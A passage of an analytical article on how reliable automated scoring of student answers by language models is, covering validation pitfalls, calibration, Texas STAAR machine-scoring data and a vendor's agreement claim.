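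A 2024 result suggests that models can't use long scales. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Thonet and colleagues found that GPT-4, scoring answers from 1 to 10, distinguished only three groups, 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10, when compared with human scores. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* therefore had its own judge use 0, 1 and 2. But the three groups are unequal, so dividing the scale into equal thirds would have put the cuts in the wrong places. It is better to collect the long scores, compare them with human ones, and merge levels that turn out to mean the same thing.

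None of these studies used student answers. The closest evidence from marking comes from Xu and Corter, who found that accuracy improved when they told the model to use the rubric's own steps of 0.25 points. Those steps are finer than whole marks, which suggests that a scorer should use the same levels as the human markers, however many there are.

### Why the middle of the scale is hardest

Merging looks most attractive in the middle of the scale, where models make most of their mistakes. The ten yes-or-no judgments per answer in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* show how large the problem is. The table gives the average number of judgments that differed from the first expert's, for a question about smoking and exercise:

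| Criteria the answer met | Second expert | Fine-tuned BERT-type model | GPT-5.2 with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

On answers that met six of the ten criteria, GPT-5.2 misjudged about three criteria and the second expert fewer than one, so the middle answers are not inherently ambiguous. More scored examples helped. On answers that met five criteria, GPT-4o misjudged an average of 3.5 criteria with two examples in the prompt and 2.4 with ten. The fine-tuned model, trained on 669 pupils' answers, misjudged 1.1. These averages are rough because only 152 answers are spread over eleven levels, and they can vary widely. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was the best of the prompted models on this question and by far the worst on a similar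 one about anaemia.

The table shows the number of wrong judgments, not the error in the total score. Two mistakes in opposite directions count as two in the table but cancel out in the total, so GPT-5.2's totals may be closer to the expert's than the table suggests.

Merging scores into classes hides scoring errors only if they stay within a class. With classes of 0–3, 4–7 and 8–10, an answer that meets six criteria belongs in the middle class, but three errors in the same direction give it a 3 or a 9, which puts it in the wrong class. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* proposes a better use for three classes, which is to accept the machine's score when it is very low or very high and send answers with predicted middle scores to a person.

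That rule works only if the model gives middle marks to partly right answers. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), four models marked exam questions with and without a rubric, and their marks clustered at the two ends of the scale. With the rubric, Gemini gave 330 marks in the bin at 0 percent and 487 in the bin at 90 percent, with far fewer in each bin between. Some of this may reflect the answers, since a Linux command often either works or doesn't. But if a model marks half-right answers near the ends of the scale, a rule that reviews only the middle would miss those mistakes.

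In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) tried a finer rubric instead of a coarser scale. Four physics instructors and GPT-4o scored 20 handwritten answers to an exam problem. Agreement between the instructors and the model was again lowest for middling answers. In the first round, the markers gave each of six skills a single score from 0 to 3 for the whole solution. In the second, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps and results in each part of the problem, and consistency improved.

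The study is small, and each round used a different set of ten answers, so easier answers may explain some of the gain. Still, Tang and colleagues' checklist avoids the choice between few levels and many. Each decision is simple, often just whether a step is present, and the points add up to a scale fine enough to preserve differences between students.

### An experiment that would settle the question

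A fair test would change one thing at a time. It could use the 4,031 DAMI answers, with a rotation that lets each group of questions serve once as the test set while the model trains on the others, and a second rotation for new answers to familiar questions:

1. Fix the class boundaries in advance, preferably from the written criteria. Repeat the experiment with a second set of boundaries to see how much depends on them.
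2. Train one model on the original marks and an identical one on the merged labels, each with several random starting points.
3. Turn the first model's predictions into classes by adding up its probabilities, and compare both models on the same classes.
4. Compute QWK separately for 5-mark and 10-mark questions, and report it on the original marks as well for the model that can give them.
5. Fit a temperature for each model on human-scored answers that neither model has trained on.
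6. Compare the models when each accepts the same share of answers, for example 20, 40 and 60 percent, and measure the remaining error in marks.
7. Have a second person mark a sample, and collapse those marks in the same way, to show how much agreement people lose.

The sixth step removes the problem of thresholds, because accepting the most confident 40 percent of predictions from either model leaves the teacher the same number of answers to mark. Measuring the three-class model's error in marks requires a rule for turning each class into a mark, such as using the average mark of the training answers in that class.

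The test needs far more answers than the 131 in the original comparison. Detecting a difference between QWKs of 0.80 and 0.70 with the usual 80 percent power takes about 300 accepted answers per model by Fisher's z, or roughly 750 test answers at 40 percent coverage. Scoring the same answers with both models would reduce the number somewhat.

The possible explanations for the DAMI result predict different outcomes. If the higher threshold caused the loss of coverage, the two models should have similar errors at equal coverage. If pooling inflated the original figure, much of the gap in QWK should vanish once the 5-mark and 10-mark questions are separated. If Raikote and colleagues are right about borderline answers, the model trained on merged labels should do worse than the other model does after its predictions are merged. The extra errors should also cluster near the class boundaries and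 move when those boundaries move.

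## Why validation agreement can overstate agreement on new answers

Raikote and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on the data-mining answers (DAMI). Its QWK was 0.826 on validation data and 0.669 on the test set. The paper's text gives this gap as 0.157, but a table in the appendix gives 0.121 because it lists the test QWK as 0.705. They don't explain the difference, but they also report 0.705 as the QWK for answers to familiar questions alone, so the table probably leaves out the new questions.

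| DAMI answers | Number | QWK | Within one mark | Average error in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | not stated | 0.826 | not stated | not stated |
| Whole test set | 261 | 0.669 | not stated | not stated |
| Second half of the test, familiar questions | 89 | 0.705 | 62% | 1.43 |
| Second half of the test, new questions | 42 | 0.365 | 48% | 2.31 |

The other results fit this reading. On the first half of the test set, the model had a QWK of 0.721 on the 127 answers it accepted. Averaging that figure with the last two rows by number of answers gives about 0.66, close to 0.669. (QWKs don't average exactly, so this is a rough check.)

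If 0.705 holds for familiar questions in general, new questions account for only about 0.04 of the gap. The other 0.12 arises on questions the model had trained on, so harder questions can't be the whole explanation. The full gap of 0.157 is also unlikely to be chance, since it is roughly four standard errors by Fisher's z with about 260 answers in each set.

The gap between validation and test QWK averaged 0.250 across the fine-tuned models. If that average covers the three models whose test results the paper lists, the two Llama models must have averaged about 0.91 QWK on validation. Qwen would then have ranked last on validation, although its test QWK was well above the smaller Llama model's and almost equal to the larger one's.

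### Validation on familiar questions

When a developer validates a model on a random sample of the scored answers, the result measures how well the model scores more answers to old questions. It is little evidence of how well the model will score answers to next year's new questions.

The US National Center for Education Statistics measured the difference in a 2021 competition to score answers to reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of American pupils. Entrants could build a separate model for each of 20 questions, with about 20,000 human-scored answers per question, and could also build a generic model for two questions that were not in the training data. According to the organisers' results page, NAEP-AS-Challenge's *reading-prediction*, the best entry on the 20 familiar questions had a QWK 0.018 below the agreement between two human markers,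 while the best generic entry was 0.314 below. The organisers judged the generic models far from ready for use.

The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo-grader* cites an estimate by Pearson, a testing company, that an automated scorer needs at least 2,000 to 5,000 human scores per question. A model for one question therefore saves money mainly when the question is reused in later years.

The same thing happens to models that judge the output of other language models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) compared how well fine-tuned judges scored new responses to training questions and responses to questions left out of training. Nearly all of them did worse on the left-out questions, and the performance of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model dropped more than that of smaller models.

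Validation on familiar questions can also favour the wrong design. Sun and colleagues found that rubric-retrieval had an advantage on new questions, but this largely disappeared on whole answers to familiar ones. A developer who validated only on such answers might well choose the simpler classifier.

The evidence from essay scoring is more mixed. The usual test is to train a model on all writing tasks (called "prompts") except one, test it on that one, and repeat until every task has been left out once. *ICLE++* (2026) objects to doing this with the ASAP essays because they mix persuasive, narrative and source-based writing with different rubrics, so a drop in agreement reflects changes in the kind of essay and the scoring criteria as well as in the topic. The ICLE++ dataset contains only persuasive essays, which allows a cleaner test of the effect of a new topic.

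*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found almost no effect of topic in a uniform set of essays, all from the TOEFL English test. The study fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays from two writing tasks and tested it on 12,100 essays from eight others. QWK ranged from 0.677 to 0.730 across the eight tasks, and chance alone could produce that spread with about 1,500 essays per task. Agreement was no higher on the two tasks closest in theme to the training tasks than on the other six.

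This shows that agreement was stable across new topics. It can't show how much agreement fell from the training topics, because none of the test essays were on those topics. Generalising across TOEFL essay topics is also unusually easy, because markers judge all the essays as argumentative writing on the same three levels. A short-answer question about a violin museum has its own correct content, which a model can't learn from other questions.

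The remedy is to hold out whole questions. A developer who expects to score both old and new questions needs a separate validation figure for each and should not average the two.

### The best of many candidates

Developers typically try several base models, prompts, learning rates and lengths of training, and keep the model with the highest validation QWK. That model is usually good, but it is also likely to have scored higher on the validation answers, by chance, than it would on new ones.

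Suppose that all candidates are equally good, with a true QWK of 0.70, and that each measured QWK has a standard error of 0.03. That is about the error one gets with 290 answers. The expected score of the winner is

expected best = 0.70 + c(m) × 0.03

where c(m) is the average maximum of m random draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Candidates | c(m) | Expected best validation QWK | Expected test QWK |
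|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.735 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.756 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.775 | 0.70 |

With 20 candidates, the developer would see a validation-to-test gap of about 0.056 even though the test answers are no harder than the validation answers.

The table assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but they all score the same validation answers and tend to make errors on the same ones. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all candidates, the expected excess for 20 candidates halves to 0.028.

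Choosing the candidate with the highest validation QWK is still worthwhile when the candidates' true QWKs differ. Suppose the true QWKs have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The candidate chosen from 20 would then have an expected validation QWK of 0.767 and an expected true QWK of 0.721. The expected gain over the average candidate is therefore 0.021, but a developer who reports the validation QWK would claim a gain of 0.067.

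NAGB's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a meeting document of the board that oversees NAEP, describes a later NAEP competition on mathematics. The runner-up, Cengiz Zopluoglu, tried 18 language models on each of ten questions, 180 combinations in all. Different models won on different questions, as would also happen if all 18 were equally good. But Math-RoBERTa won four of the ten, and the chance that any of 18 equally good models would win that many is only about 3 percent. Math-RoBERTa was therefore probably better than most of the others, while several of the remaining winners may have been lucky.

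Choosing the model with the highest validation score overstates its agreement more when the validation set is small. In the reading competition, each question had on average about 118 validation answers with two human scores and about 23,000 with one. If 18 models all had a true QWK of 0.80, the highest validation QWK among them would overstate it by up to 0.06 on the 118 answers and by less than 0.005 on the 23,000.

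Selection can happen during training, where it is easy to overlook. Ormerod and Kwako trained each model for up to ten passes through the data and kept the version with the best QWK on a development set of 145 to 362 answers, so each pass added a candidate. They reported results on separate test answers, so luck in this selection did not inflate their published figures, but their development figures would have been too high.

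On DAMI, selection can't explain much of the gap between validation and test. A QWK of 0.826 on 260 answers has a standard error of about 0.02, so even picking the best of 20 independent candidates would raise the validation score by only about 0.04 through chance.

The usual remedy is nested selection. The developer splits the data into an outer training part and an outer test part, chooses among the candidates using only the training part, and measures the winner on the test part. Repeating this for five outer splits estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of candidate. With 20 candidates, five outer splits and five inner splits within each, the developer trains 505 models. At 90 minutes per model, the time Raikote and colleagues needed, this takes about a month. Using a single inner split reduces it to about a week.

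### Answers that serve twice

A model can do well on validation answers because it has trained on them. This may have happened on DAMI, where the totals add up only if the 260 calibration answers are also in another set, most likely the training set. Raikote and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set for DAMI, and the 0.826 may well come from these 260 answers.

If so, part of the 0.826 reflects memorization, which would explain why agreement fell by about 0.12 even on familiar questions. The evidence isn't conclusive. A model that had trained on the validation answers six times, as this one did on its training data, might be expected to reach more than 0.826. The calibration answers also cover only 12 questions, while the test covers 53, so they may have been easier or had a different mix of 5- and 10-mark questions. A list of answer identifiers for each set would show whether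 the sets overlap.

The same count for SciEntsBank, 10,804 answers minus 4,969 for training, 540 for calibration and 733 for testing, leaves 4,562, which is exactly the size of that collection's test on unseen subject areas.

Test answers can also influence design decisions. Raikote and colleagues write that they chose the confidence threshold on the calibration set. But in describing their design experiments, they report that a threshold of 0.5 accepted too few answers in the second half of the test set (17.6 percent), and that a threshold of 0.4 "recovers practical coverage" there. They therefore seem to have chosen the final threshold after seeing the held-out results. With only two thresholds the bias is small, and the chosen one had the lower QWK, 0.882 against 0.916. But the second half of the test set can no longer be used to estimate the coverage a school would get from a threshold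 fixed beforehand.

The EngSAF results have the same problem. The only QWK above 0.80 was 0.840, which came from trying a second threshold on the last test batch after the first threshold had given 0.672.

Different studies can also reuse the same test set. Ormerod and Kwako divided the ASAP answers as earlier studies had so that readers could compare results. This is good practice for each paper, but Hardy found 890 results on the ten ASAP short-answer questions, and some of the methods the field kept are ones that happened to suit these test answers. The ASAP answers have also been public since 2012, so a language model's original training text may have included them.

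Hiding the human scores helps only if researchers can't check their results too often. The platform that Seuti and Ray Choudhury built allows five uploads a minute, which protects the server but still lets an entrant make hundreds of uploads a day and keep whatever raised the score. The NAEP organisers set stricter rules: entrants received the test answers without scores and submitted one set of predictions by a deadline, with a technical report that had to pass review before anyone measured accuracy.

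Ensembles create a subtler form of reuse. *Kaggle Automated Essay Scoring 2.0*, an entrant's account of a 2024 competition, describes a system in which seven versions of the language model DeBERTa estimate score probabilities, and a second program, built from decision trees, turns these into a final score. The second program should be trained only on probabilities for essays that the DeBERTa version producing them had not trained on. Otherwise it gives DeBERTa's probabilities too much weight, because they are more accurate for essays DeBERTa has trained on than for new ones.

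### Near-duplicate answers

Short answers to the same question are often nearly identical. One fourth-grade question in the NAEP reading data had 26,000 answers averaging fewer than 15 words, so many must have been almost the same. If a random split puts one copy in the training set and another in the validation set, the model can score the second by matching it to the first.

Suppose that 30 of 100 validation answers have a near-copy in the training data. The model scores 95 percent of these correctly and 65 percent of the others, so its accuracy is 74 percent. If only 10 of 100 answers in a new exam have a near-copy, its accuracy falls to 68 percent.

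If next year's pupils will write the same stock phrases, near-copies in the validation set represent the new answers fairly, and a scorer can legitimately rely on them. Validation agreement is misleading when the answers resemble each other for a reason that won't recur, such as two pupils copying from each other, one student submitting the same text twice, or a class repeating its teacher's phrase.

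Developers can also create duplicates themselves. One of the winning teams in the NAEP mathematics competition, led by Scott Crossley, added paraphrases of high-scoring answers to its training data because such answers were rare. This is a sensible way to balance the data if developers split it before paraphrasing. Otherwise, an answer can end up in the validation set and its paraphrase in the training set.

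Questions can be near-duplicates too. Last year's PageRank problem with different numbers may count as a new question, but the model has already seen the method and the typical errors. "Unseen" questions drawn from several years of one course may therefore be easier to score than questions on new material. Raikote and colleagues don't mention removing duplicate answers or checking for variants of questions.

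To keep near-copies from appearing on both sides of the split, the developer first compares all answers to a question, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and spelling. A measure of similarity in meaning is used to find close paraphrases. The developer then puts each whole group of near-copies on one side of the split. Reporting agreement separately for validation answers with and without a close match in training shows how much the model depends on these matches.

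### Later classes and revised criteria

Raikote and colleagues define distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of questions q, answers a and grades g in training and in later use. One can split that distribution into three factors:

P(q, a, g) = P(q) × P(a | q) × P(g | q, a)

| What changes | Factor | Can a school notice without new human scores? |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | P(q) | Yes, because it set them |
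| How students answer a given question | P(a given q) | Partly, by comparing length, wording and topics with earlier years |
| How teachers score a given answer | P(g given q and a) | No, unless someone announces the change |

The last change is the hardest to spot because the answers look the same as before. Suppose that on the solar-cell question from the beginning, 20 pupils in a class earn 0, 30 earn 1 and 50 earn 2, and the model matches the teacher on all of them. Next year the teachers decide that "voltage" is no longer an acceptable substitute for electrical energy, which lowers 20 of the 2s to 1s. If the new class writes the same answers, the model gives the same scores with the same confidence, but its QWK falls from 1.00 to 0.82.

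*When Rubrics Change* (2026) treats a revised rubric as a separate problem from new writing tasks. It trains essay scorers on one set of critical-thinking rubrics and tests them on another. It also examines whether it helps to add an intermediate description of the essay's traits that doesn't depend on any rubric, or to include the target essays in training.

CHiL(L)Grader's design separates exams by year, but Raikote and colleagues describe the DAMI split only by numbers of answers and questions. The gap of 0.157 may therefore not reflect differences between one year's class and the next, and a school that used the model the following year could see a larger drop. Their later system, *CHiLLER*, was used on a real new exam, and the temperature from earlier years left it overconfident.

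A hosted model can also change while the students stay the same. Pack and colleagues found that GPT-4's reliability on essays fell within 90 days, so a validation result may not hold later.

A school with several years of marked exams can measure the effect of time by training a model on the earlier years and testing it on the latest. Comparing that result with one from a random split of all years shows how much agreement drops when the model scores a later year's answers. Today's teachers can also re-mark a sample of old answers, without seeing the old scores, to find out whether the students or the markers changed.

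### Gaps that are partly chance

A small test set can create, hide or reverse a gap between validation and test agreement. The NAEP organisers gave all three top entries the grand prize because their QWK scores differed by only 0.011 and a different set of answers could easily have changed their order.

Data-science competitions on the website Kaggle score systems on both validation and test answers. Entrants see their results for one part of the hidden answers on a public leaderboard and may adjust their systems in response. The final ranking, on the private leaderboard, uses the other part. In the 2024 essay competition, entrants received 17,307 of about 24,000 argumentative essays, and the rest stayed hidden.

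Too much tuning to the public part should lower scores on the private part, but the team that finished 1,495th scored slightly higher there. *Automated Essay Scoring 2.0*, the team's project page, reports a QWK of 0.808 on the public part and 0.821 on the private part. If the public part held a third of roughly 7,000 hidden essays, the difference of 0.013 is about one and a half standard errors, so it is probably due to chance. One mid-ranking team's own account can't show how leading entrants fared after months of tuning.

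Later researchers have no such check for the first ASAP essay competition, held in 2012, so they use cross-validation, testing on each part of the public essays in turn. Ormerod and Kwako followed a split that uses three fifths of each essay set for training, one fifth for development and one fifth for testing, and then rotates these roles. Each essay is used for testing once, which reduces noise. But all five parts of a set answer the same writing task, so this kind of cross-validation still measures agreement on familiar tasks.

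Even essay results from new tasks are easy to overinterpret. *Activations as Features* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models and tested them on ASAP tasks left out of training. Agreement on task 7 was poor, so the researchers also tried removing it from the training data. Most results on the other tasks improved, by as much as 23 percent for one trait on task 8. Adding training data evidently does not always help when the scales and criteria differ. But the researchers devised this experiment after seeing the test results, and task 8 has by far the fewest essays of the eight tasks, so the largest gain is the one most likely to shrink on new essays.

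A single faulty record can also matter. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested scorers on two computer-science exams, with 114 and 208 held-out students. One student's mark from the first human grader was recorded as 0.0, although the second grader had given a real mark. That student alone accounted for 0.21 to 0.25 of an apparent difference between the two graders. The researchers treated the difference as an artefact, and all of their paired bootstrap intervals included zero.

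For new questions, the number of questions usually limits precision more than the number of answers. Ormerod and Kwako list GPT-4's QWK on each of the ten ASAP short-answer questions, for which it had no fine-tuning. The ten figures have a standard deviation of 0.125. If other questions vary as much, the average QWK over a sample of new questions has these standard errors:

| New questions in the test | Standard error of the average QWK |
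|---|---|
| 2 (NAEP generic models) | 0.088 |
| 14 (DAMI) | 0.033 |
| 22 (*ALICE*) | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.018 |

These figures assume enough answers to each question. DAMI has only six per new question, so its true uncertainty is larger. The NAEP gap of 0.314 is more than three standard errors, so it's very unlikely to be due to which two questions were used, though its exact size could be.

### Why calibration fails along with agreement

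A developer also chooses the temperature and threshold on old data, and these settings can fail on new answers even when the ranking of answers by confidence still holds. In the invented 10-mark example above, the program accepted the answer when it used DAMI's temperature and sent it to the teacher when it used EngSAF's.

The calibration answers usually come from questions the model has trained on, where it is right more often. On SciEntsBank, by design, all the calibration answers came from training questions and all the test answers from new ones. That may be why the program accepted 70 percent of the first test batch although the QWK of those answers was only 0.436.

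Mixing familiar and new questions in the calibration set doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single temperature fits only the average. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.65 on every answer, and scores 80 percent of the answers to familiar questions correctly but only 50 percent of those to new ones. With equal numbers of both, it looks perfectly calibrated. On an exam with only new questions, its confidence is too high by 0.15, and a threshold of 0.6 accepts all its scores, even though half are wrong.

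Until people have scored a random sample of the new exam, it is safer to fit one temperature on answers to familiar questions and another on answers to new ones, and to send all answers to a new question to a teacher if there is no suitable calibration set.

### A procedure for validation

A developer with several years of marked exams could avoid most of these problems as follows.

1. **Count and clean.** Give every answer an identifier, check that the sets add up to the whole, and correct impossible marks. Put near-identical answers, variants of the same question and all answers by one student into groups that no split may divide. Where students answer many questions, this may mean dropping some answers from the training set.
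2. **Set aside the latest exam as the test.** It should contain both repeated and new questions, and someone other than the developer should keep the human scores.
3. **Rotate whole questions through validation.** Split the remaining questions into about five groups, train on four and validate on the fifth. Keep back some answers to the four training groups as well, for a separate figure on familiar questions.
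4. **Nest the selection.** Within each rotation, choose the model, prompt and length of training using only the four training groups. The fifth then measures the result of the choice.
5. **Fix the confidence settings.** Fit the temperature and choose the threshold on human-scored answers that the final model has not trained on, and write both down before the test.
6. **Open the test once.** Report QWK for each question where there are enough answers, and the averages for repeated and new questions next to the matching validation figures.

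To compute the intervals, the developer bootstraps whole questions and averages their QWKs in each resample. If results vary as much as GPT-4's did above, a test with 24 new questions gives an interval of about ±0.05.

Few single exams have that many new questions, which is the main reason for the rotation in step 3. DAMI has at least 67 distinct questions, 53 in the training set and 14 unseen. If each serves once as a new question, the standard error of the average over all 67 falls to about 0.015. The test on the latest exam is then needed only to show whether a new class or new markers lower agreement further.

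If the developer changes the scorer because of a disappointing test result, that exam counts as validation data from then on, and the next year's exam becomes the test.

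## Machine scoring in live examinations

An agency that scores real students by machine can keep checking the machine against human markers, and Texas has published unusually detailed results of such checks. Its annual tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), include open questions from third grade to the end of high-school English II. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began using an automated scoring engine on them in December 2023. Its *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers the following spring, when the engine and human markers scored 9,690,388 answers to 24 reading and writing questions.

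### What kind of engine Texas uses

Cambium Assessment, a testing company, supplies the scoring engine. It trained a separate model for each question on most of the human-scored answers from field tests in 2022 and 2023, and kept 15 percent to evaluate the models.

In Texas, each question has two models, one of which Cambium calls "classical". Florida also uses Cambium's engine, and its Department of Education describes both models in *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023). The classical model measures features such as grammar, spelling and sentence quality, and the other is a language model fine-tuned for each question. The language model usually does better. Texas probably uses the same pair, because its second model also agreed with people more closely than the classical one on both essay traits in all eight grades.

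State officials distinguish the engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT, stressing that it does not "learn" from one response to the next (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). The distinction is fair because the engine returns a score and writes no text, but the officials' reason is weak. A chatbot's weights don't change between replies either, and Cambium retrained every Texas model on that spring's live answers before computing the final scores. The engine resembles the fine-tuned classifiers described earlier, with an older feature-based scorer alongside them.

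On essays, the engine imitates a pair of human markers. Two people each give 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation), and a student's score is the sum. One model learns from the first marker's scores and the other from the second's. The program then computes the probability of every possible sum. For a sum of 2 on conventions this is

P(2) = P₁(0)P₂(2) + P₁(1)P₂(1) + P₁(2)P₂(0)

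Suppose one model gives the scores 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The most probable score from each model is 1, and adding these gives a total of 2. But the student gets 3, because a total of 3 has a probability of 0.39 and a total of 2 has a probability of only 0.37.

### Which answers go to people

The engine scores every answer to the English-language tests, and people score all answers to the Spanish ones. When an English answer also goes to a person, the human score replaces the engine's. The human markers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them. In spring 2024 the answers divided as follows:

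| Route | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Random check by a person | 9.6% |
| Unusual answer, such as one full of unknown words | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 16.4% |
| Engine alone | 71.8% |

A separate statistical model estimates confidence by predicting whether the engine's score will match the human one. Texas sends an answer to a person if its confidence falls below the 10th percentile. The share sent to people was above 10 percent because either the original or the retrained scorer could flag an answer.

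A percentile cutoff controls how much people mark, but not the quality of the scores the engine gives alone. On a ninth-grade question about rewriting sentences, people marked 75,321 low-confidence answers and gave the same score as the engine on 95.1 percent of them. Two people agreed with each other on 94.6 percent. The human marking changed few scores and might have been more useful on the essays.

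### What people found when they marked the same answers

Each figure below is an average over eight questions, one per grade, and shows how often two scores were identical:

| Type of question | Random sample: two people | Random sample: engine and person | Low confidence: two people | Low confidence: engine and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 0 to 1 | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
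| Short answer, 0 to 2 | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| Essay conventions, 0 to 4 | – | 57.9% | – | 38.0% |
| Essay ideas, 0 to 6 | – | 53.8% | – | 38.4% |

On short answers, the engine agreed with human markers slightly more often than they agreed with each other. On essay totals, quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.81 and 0.92, but there is no figure for agreement between people to compare this with, because the two markers together produce only one total. On the scale that a single marker uses, two people agreed exactly on 60 to 74 percent of essays, and the stronger model agreed exactly with one of them on 64 to 76 percent.

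The routing finds the harder answers, and people also disagree more on those. Removing the low-confidence answers from the random-sample figures suggests that the scores the engine gave alone match a human score on roughly 98 percent of one-point answers, 83 percent of two-point answers, 63 percent of conventions scores and 58 percent of ideas scores. The routing therefore improves agreement on the essay scores by only a few percentage points.

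Cambium reports that every question met all its criteria on the random sample. The criteria are the usual limits on the mean difference and the loss of QWK, plus a rule that exact agreement may fall at most 5.25 points below the agreement between two human scorers. But the random sample is not a clean test, because Cambium took its retraining answers from it, and the engine had trained on roughly a quarter of the sample's short answers and 15 percent of its essays.

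Cambium also tested the engine on answers held out of the retraining. These were easier to score, because they were mostly answers on which two people had agreed. Even so, one tenth-grade question failed. The engine matched people on 77.0 percent of the answers, 7.1 points below the human figure. On the random sample the shortfall was 4.6 points, and the question passed. The random sample for that question contains about 32,000 answers that were not used in the retraining, so Cambium could have reported agreement on those alone.

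### Essays that score zero by rule

The engine gives some answers a zero without human review. An essay gets an automatic zero if it is blank, has eight words or fewer, is mainly in Spanish, is repetitive, consists of a refusal such as "I don't know", or copies at least 80 percent of its text from the test. In spring 2024, these rules applied to about 10 percent of essays (some 320,000) and almost 16 percent of third graders' essays.

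The program applies these rules before it draws the random sample, so the random check leaves out the essays they apply to. Most of those essays probably deserve their zeros. People marked the answers that the engine flagged for unknown words and gave zeros to 97 to 100 percent of them, depending on the question. The other rules need the same test, especially the one on copying, which could give a zero to a pupil who quotes at length.

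The first public dispute over the engine was about zero scores. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the autumn 2023 English II test got zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the marking. The agency replied that many autumn candidates were retaking a test they had failed. Because both the students and the scoring had changed, the comparison can't show which one caused the rise.

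The spring 2024 data offer a better comparison, because people and the engine scored the same essays. In all eight grades, the engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did. In fifth grade, it gave zeros to 38 percent of essays, while people gave them to 47 percent. The comparison excludes zeros given by rule and covers the retrained spring models, so it doesn't settle what happened in the autumn.

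### Agreement by student group

Cambium repeated its checks for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poor families, and English learners. On two-point questions, average QWK ranged only from 0.78 to 0.81 across the groups. The tenth-grade question that failed on the held-out answers also missed the limit on exact agreement by less than a point for boys and for English learners.

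These results make it unlikely that the engine treats the groups very differently from the way human markers do. They can't reveal a bias that the engine has learned from those markers. Averages over eight questions can also hide errors in opposite directions, so the agency's separate figures for each question are useful.

### Rescoring requests in 2026

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a student's answer. According to Menchaca, they made 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally given 58 percent of the raised scores, and people had given the other 42 percent.

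The 13,300 answers that got a higher score amount to 21 percent of rescoring requests and about 0.14 percent of all answers, but neither figure is an error rate. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of the same article, gives the number of students as more than 3.2 million, which makes about 9.6 million answers if each student had three open questions, as in 2024.

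The requests are not a random sample, because schools chose which answers to contest and had reason to pick those most likely to gain points. Each rescore carries a fee, which is waived only if the score changes (Texas Education Agency, *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses*, 2023). Test results also affect the state's school ratings, and five failing years in a row can lead to a state takeover. Corrections doubled between 2025 and 2026 while requests tripled, so the share of requests that raised a score fell from about 31 to 21 percent. Schools may have contested their strongest cases first, or become less selective.

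The count includes only raised scores. Schools have no incentive to contest an answer that the engine scored too generously, so the count misses errors in the students' favour.

The 58 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers the engine scored. If that share was still about 72 percent, as in 2024, then answers first scored by a person were almost twice as likely to have their scores raised as answers first scored by the engine. This wouldn't show that the engine is more accurate, because people score the hardest answers.

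Some of the raised scores may not correct a mistake. On two-point questions, two human markers give different scores about a quarter of the time. If the second marker gives the higher score in half of those cases, a second marking would raise about 12 percent of scores even on randomly chosen answers.

These figures are separate from another correction in 2026. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit on questions that ask for a number, word or phrase. The engine had scored none of those answers. Content experts decided to accept some answers that the original rules had rejected, such as "ferst" for "first".

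### A vendor's figure of 98.3 percent

Companies also sell scorers to teachers for practice work, and often advertise them mainly with an agreement figure. CoGrader announced in a November 2026 press release, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (EdTech Chronicle, 2026), that its grader came within one point of the official score on 98.3 percent of 1,764 STAAR answers.

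Agreement within one point was 99.7 percent on short answers and 96.0 percent on essays. Given the overall rate, this implies that about 62 percent of the answers were short. Texas scores short answers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2, so agreement within one point on them is almost guaranteed. CoGrader also reports exact agreement of 80.4 percent.

CoGrader's chief executive says the state's standard for two human markers is agreement within one point. That is true only for essays. If two markers give a short answer different scores, the answer goes to an expert.

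The test answers came from the state's scoring guides and training materials for markers. Educators choose many such answers because they clearly illustrate a score, so they are probably easier to score than answers from a live exam. CoGrader compares its 80.4 percent with exact agreement of 63 to 75 percent between trained markers, but the comparison means little if those markers scored ordinary answers. The grader also receives the published scoring guides as calibration material. If those guides included any of the test answers, the model had already been given their scores.

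### Marks that are too high on average

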